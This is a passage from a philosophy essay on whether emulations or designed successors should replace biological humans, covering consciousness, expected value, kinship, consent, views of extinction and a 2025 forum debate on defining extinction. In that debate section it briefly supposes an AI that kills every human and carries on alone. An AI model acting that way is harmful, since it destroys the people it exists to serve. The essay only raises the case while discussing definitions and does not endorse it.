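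Searle had imagined a version of this operation in which the patient realises he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice report that he can see a red object. Chalmers objected that this patient has a new belief, that he is going blind, although nothing in the workings of his brain has changed to produce it. This is a good objection, at least for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on how the brain works. But it doesn't prove that emulations would be conscious, because a person could be wrong about her own experience in a way that seems bizarre to us.

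Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), recommended waiting for evidence. She proposed a test in which surgeons replace a small part of a person's brain with a chip and the person reports whether any experience is missing. If so, that kind of chip may be made of the wrong material for consciousness. But as with gradual replacement, a perfect chip would leave the person's report unchanged, so the test helps mainly when the chip is imperfect.

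We might therefore have to decide without knowing. Suppose we are 10% confident that emulations are conscious, and that a world of conscious emulations would be 20 times as good as a human one. The expected value of Universal Upload is then

0.1 × 20 = 2

or twice the value of staying human, even though there is a 90% chance that it leaves nobody behind. William MacAskill considered a gamble with the same numbers in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). One option was an excellent civilisation for certain, and the other was a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the same civilisation at 20 times the size. He thought choosing the gamble was problematic. He also admitted that the alternatives, on which extra value counts for less and less, have serious problems of their own.

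Shiller accepts that doubts about consciousness are very reasonable, but points out that they leave the moral question untouched. Someone whose only objection is that machines can't feel would have to support replacement if it turned out that they could. (Competition might also remove consciousness from emulations that began with it.)

People who care mainly about achievements may care less whether our successors are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça would accept successors that were either sentient or rational. They suggest that even successors without consciousness could pass on our knowledge and skills as a gift to any aliens who visited, though a well-built library could also do some of this.

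### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to continue. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to sustain it.

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees grow, whereas we can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes. If humanity has final value, we have a reason to create enough people to keep it going, but not to create as many as possible.

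Burning a good painting is a loss even if somebody hangs a better one in its place. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could exchange them for somewhat better ones. This view weakens the appeal of replacing humanity with 13 trillion emulations.

Emulations might be humanity's next stage rather than its replacement. Frick finds humanity's value in capacities such as language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history, all of which emulations would have. He also imagines generations of humans who each start from scratch, with no idea that anyone lived before them, and says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost. Emulations who remember earlier generations seem to preserve more of humanity in this respect than biological humans who know nothing of them.

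Shiller discusses a related objection, that humans add to the world's diversity and deserve protection for the same reasons as gorillas and blue whales. He replies that designed creatures could be far more varied than people, and adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He gives up much of his conclusion with this last reply. If the successors could keep a few thousand humans using almost no resources, no one needs to engineer extinction, and the remaining dispute is about how many humans there should be.

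### Favouring our own kind

One could also resist the argument by rejecting step 1 and saying that it is acceptable to care more about humans because we are human. Finneron-Burns relied on this idea when she made kinship part of the definition of humanity. Shiller thinks such attachments resemble biases towards one's own sex or race, and that we should set them aside.

Bernard Williams, in the essay she draws on, imagined benevolent and very well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought anyone who tried to settle the matter by checking the aliens' reasoning had missed the point, and that the appropriate question was which side you were on. His view has some support, since few people would help carry out the aliens' plan, however good the calculation. But racists have also asked people which side they were on, so the question alone can't justify the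 answer.

A more modest view is that partiality gives us reasons to prolong our species, but only for a while. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to do so will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these to reverse eventually and favor a quicker end. Our descendants would then face a possibly tragic conflict between what they owe each other and what would be best overall.

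Kinship is also a much better argument against replacement by synthetic AI than against replacement by emulations. A woman whose father has uploaded may feel far closer to him than to a biological stranger. If what matters is whom we love and recognise as our own, some emulations would qualify from the start.

### Losing what was valuable

Even if better successors are possible, we might build the wrong ones. Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections make our lives deeper, and sensibly replies that successors could have imperfections too, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. But to improve on evolution, designers would have to know roughly how much misery is right, and for which beings.

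Lavazza and Vilaça expect choosing the successors' traits to be very hard. In an emergency there might be no time for a democratic decision, so they suggest giving the choice to an algorithm that weighs the relevant data. Someone would still have to decide which data were relevant, and a mistake in that decision could shape every later generation.

Emulations avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to list human virtues to copy a person who has them. The danger is that if employers copy a few hundred excellent workers billions of times, the emulated population may be enormous but less varied than that of a small town. In the symposium, David Manheim asked whether large numbers of nearly identical lives are worth as much as the same number of different ones. If they aren't, a trillion copies of one contented person might add little value beyond the first.

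There is also a strong case for waiting. Shiller points out that the benefits of a perpetual utopia would be very large because they would go to every later generation. A delay would lose only a small share of them. If the successors' civilisation would last a million years, putting off replacement for a century to check the arguments would lose about 0.01% of that time. During that century, humans and successors could live side by side and find out what each was like, whereas a world that replaced humans too early might be unable to bring them back.

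### When not everyone agrees

Shiller has in mind people choosing to have artificial children, or a human population that shrinks with each generation. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children.

As with parents choosing modified children, complete replacement would probably require forcing the people who refused. If even 0.1% of eight billion people did, eight million humans would remain. Forcing them would break Shiller's conditions, so someone who accepts his whole argument should probably expect replacement to leave a human minority.

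Consent protects only people who already exist. Nobody can ask the unborn whether they would prefer to be human, and an emulation that engineers have edited to enjoy its work didn't agree to the edit. So even unanimous consent among humans wouldn't settle whether the resulting world was good.

### How humans disappear and what is lost afterwards

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as we might distinguish dying from being dead. Torres also sorts views about human extinction into three groups.

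- *Equivalence views*: extinction is bad only insofar as the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.
- *Further-loss views*: being extinct is an additional loss, perhaps a far greater one, because of everything that will now never exist. Parfit thought that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.
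- *Pro-extinction views*: being extinct would be better than continuing. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing as a way to get there. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks that people should stop having children.

Mogensen explains why many people find equivalence views incomplete. Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly, so the deaths alone can't fully explain what is special about extinction. The difference seems to be that other people ordinarily survive them. When emulations replace humans, somebody survives, and whether the replacement is a loss depends on whether they are the right sort of survivors.

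| View | Universal Upload | Emulation Massacre |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, unless the scan kills people or they suffer | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further loss, if emulations carry on what matters | No further loss | Terrible for the victims, but no further loss |
| Further loss, if only biological humans do | A great loss, although everyone chose it | Terrible for the victims, and a great loss as well |
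| Pro-extinction, because life contains too much suffering | Better only if emulations suffer less than humans would have | Wrong as a method, and better afterwards only on the same condition |

On an equivalence view, Universal Upload is harmless if people survive the scan, which is disputed, and one of the worst events in history if they do not.

Further-loss views can give an uncomfortable verdict on the massacre. Suppose eight billion victims each lose 40 years of life, or 320 billion years in total. If the land and energy they used could support a trillion happy emulations, those emulations would live that many years between them in under four months. Anyone who simply adds up good lives must then say that the world is soon better off than if the killers had spared the victims. They can still call the killing a monstrous wrong, because an act can be wrong even if it leads to a better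 world, but to say so they need a principle about rights that adding up lives doesn't provide.

Pessimists have little reason to welcome the replacement of humans by posthumans or whole brain emulations. If conscious life is mostly suffering, replacing eight billion sufferers with a trillion makes matters much worse. Like the pessimists, Shiller prefers a world without *Homo sapiens*, but because he expects the lives that follow to be wonderful.

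### The 2025 debate over digital minds

For a week in March 2025, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether it was better to work on reducing the chance of "our" extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life's, on the grounds that most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing.

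In the *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question, because under it, extinction would not include a case where an AI killed every human this century and carried on by itself. He ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning.

Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, suggested a compromise in which a world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, while a world run by an AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt was unhappy with this too, because people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about whether an extinction had happened. He also asked how to classify a case where one small component of the AI had a little moral value.

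Cotton-Barratt preferred a scheme that MacAskill had proposed during the week, with four aims: ensuring that there is any future at all, improving futures that humans control, improving futures that AI controls, and making human control more likely. MacAskill counted posthumans and uploads as members of the human lineage, so by his definitions Universal Upload wouldn't be human extinction, and emulations in power would presumably count as human control. Cotton-Barratt's complaint applies much less to this scheme, but the scheme depends more on the distinction between uploads and AIs, and a heavily edited emulation could be classed as either.

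The definition of extinction had a large effect on the estimates. One symposium participant, writing as finm, put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because surviving AI counted as survival. Greg Colbourn, who doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally, put it at about 90% unless governments enforced a global halt. Colbourn is also far more pessimistic about AI in general, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

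Shiller, who also took part, was sceptical that extra work on preventing extinction would make much difference, since people in general already have reason to worry about it. He thought far fewer people were working out how to reach a worthwhile future.

### Whose values the definitions contain

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised such definitions in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that an influential part of existential risk research rests on what they called a techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a utilitarian concern with total value, and a strong focus on the very long term. When researchers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, and take that potential to mean a vast posthuman civilisation, anyone who adopts the definition also accepts a controversial ideal. Cremer and Kemp also thought it undemocratic for a small and unrepresentative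 group to settle such questions for everyone.

The debate week's footnote illustrates the problem. It used a moral claim about digital minds to justify a definition, so voters who disagreed with the claim had to either ignore the definition or answer a question they didn't care about.

No definition of humanity is neutral. Counting only *Homo sapiens* treats the loss of the species as the thing to prevent, which Shiller would dispute. One can also speak of humanity's potential without assuming that it is posthuman. Both points support Cremer and Kemp's advice to study how likely extinction is separately from which futures are desirable. Shiller and Finneron-Burns could both use an estimate of the chance that no biological humans will be alive in 2100, but an estimate of the chance of losing "our potential" is useful only to readers who share the author's idea of that potential.

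Cremer and Kemp also wanted far more people to have a say in which risks to take and which futures to aim for. A wider public might well take a view of successors that many researchers wouldn't like. If most people chose to remain biological humans and made that choice irreversible, it would count as a crunch under Bostrom's scheme, and so as an existential catastrophe.
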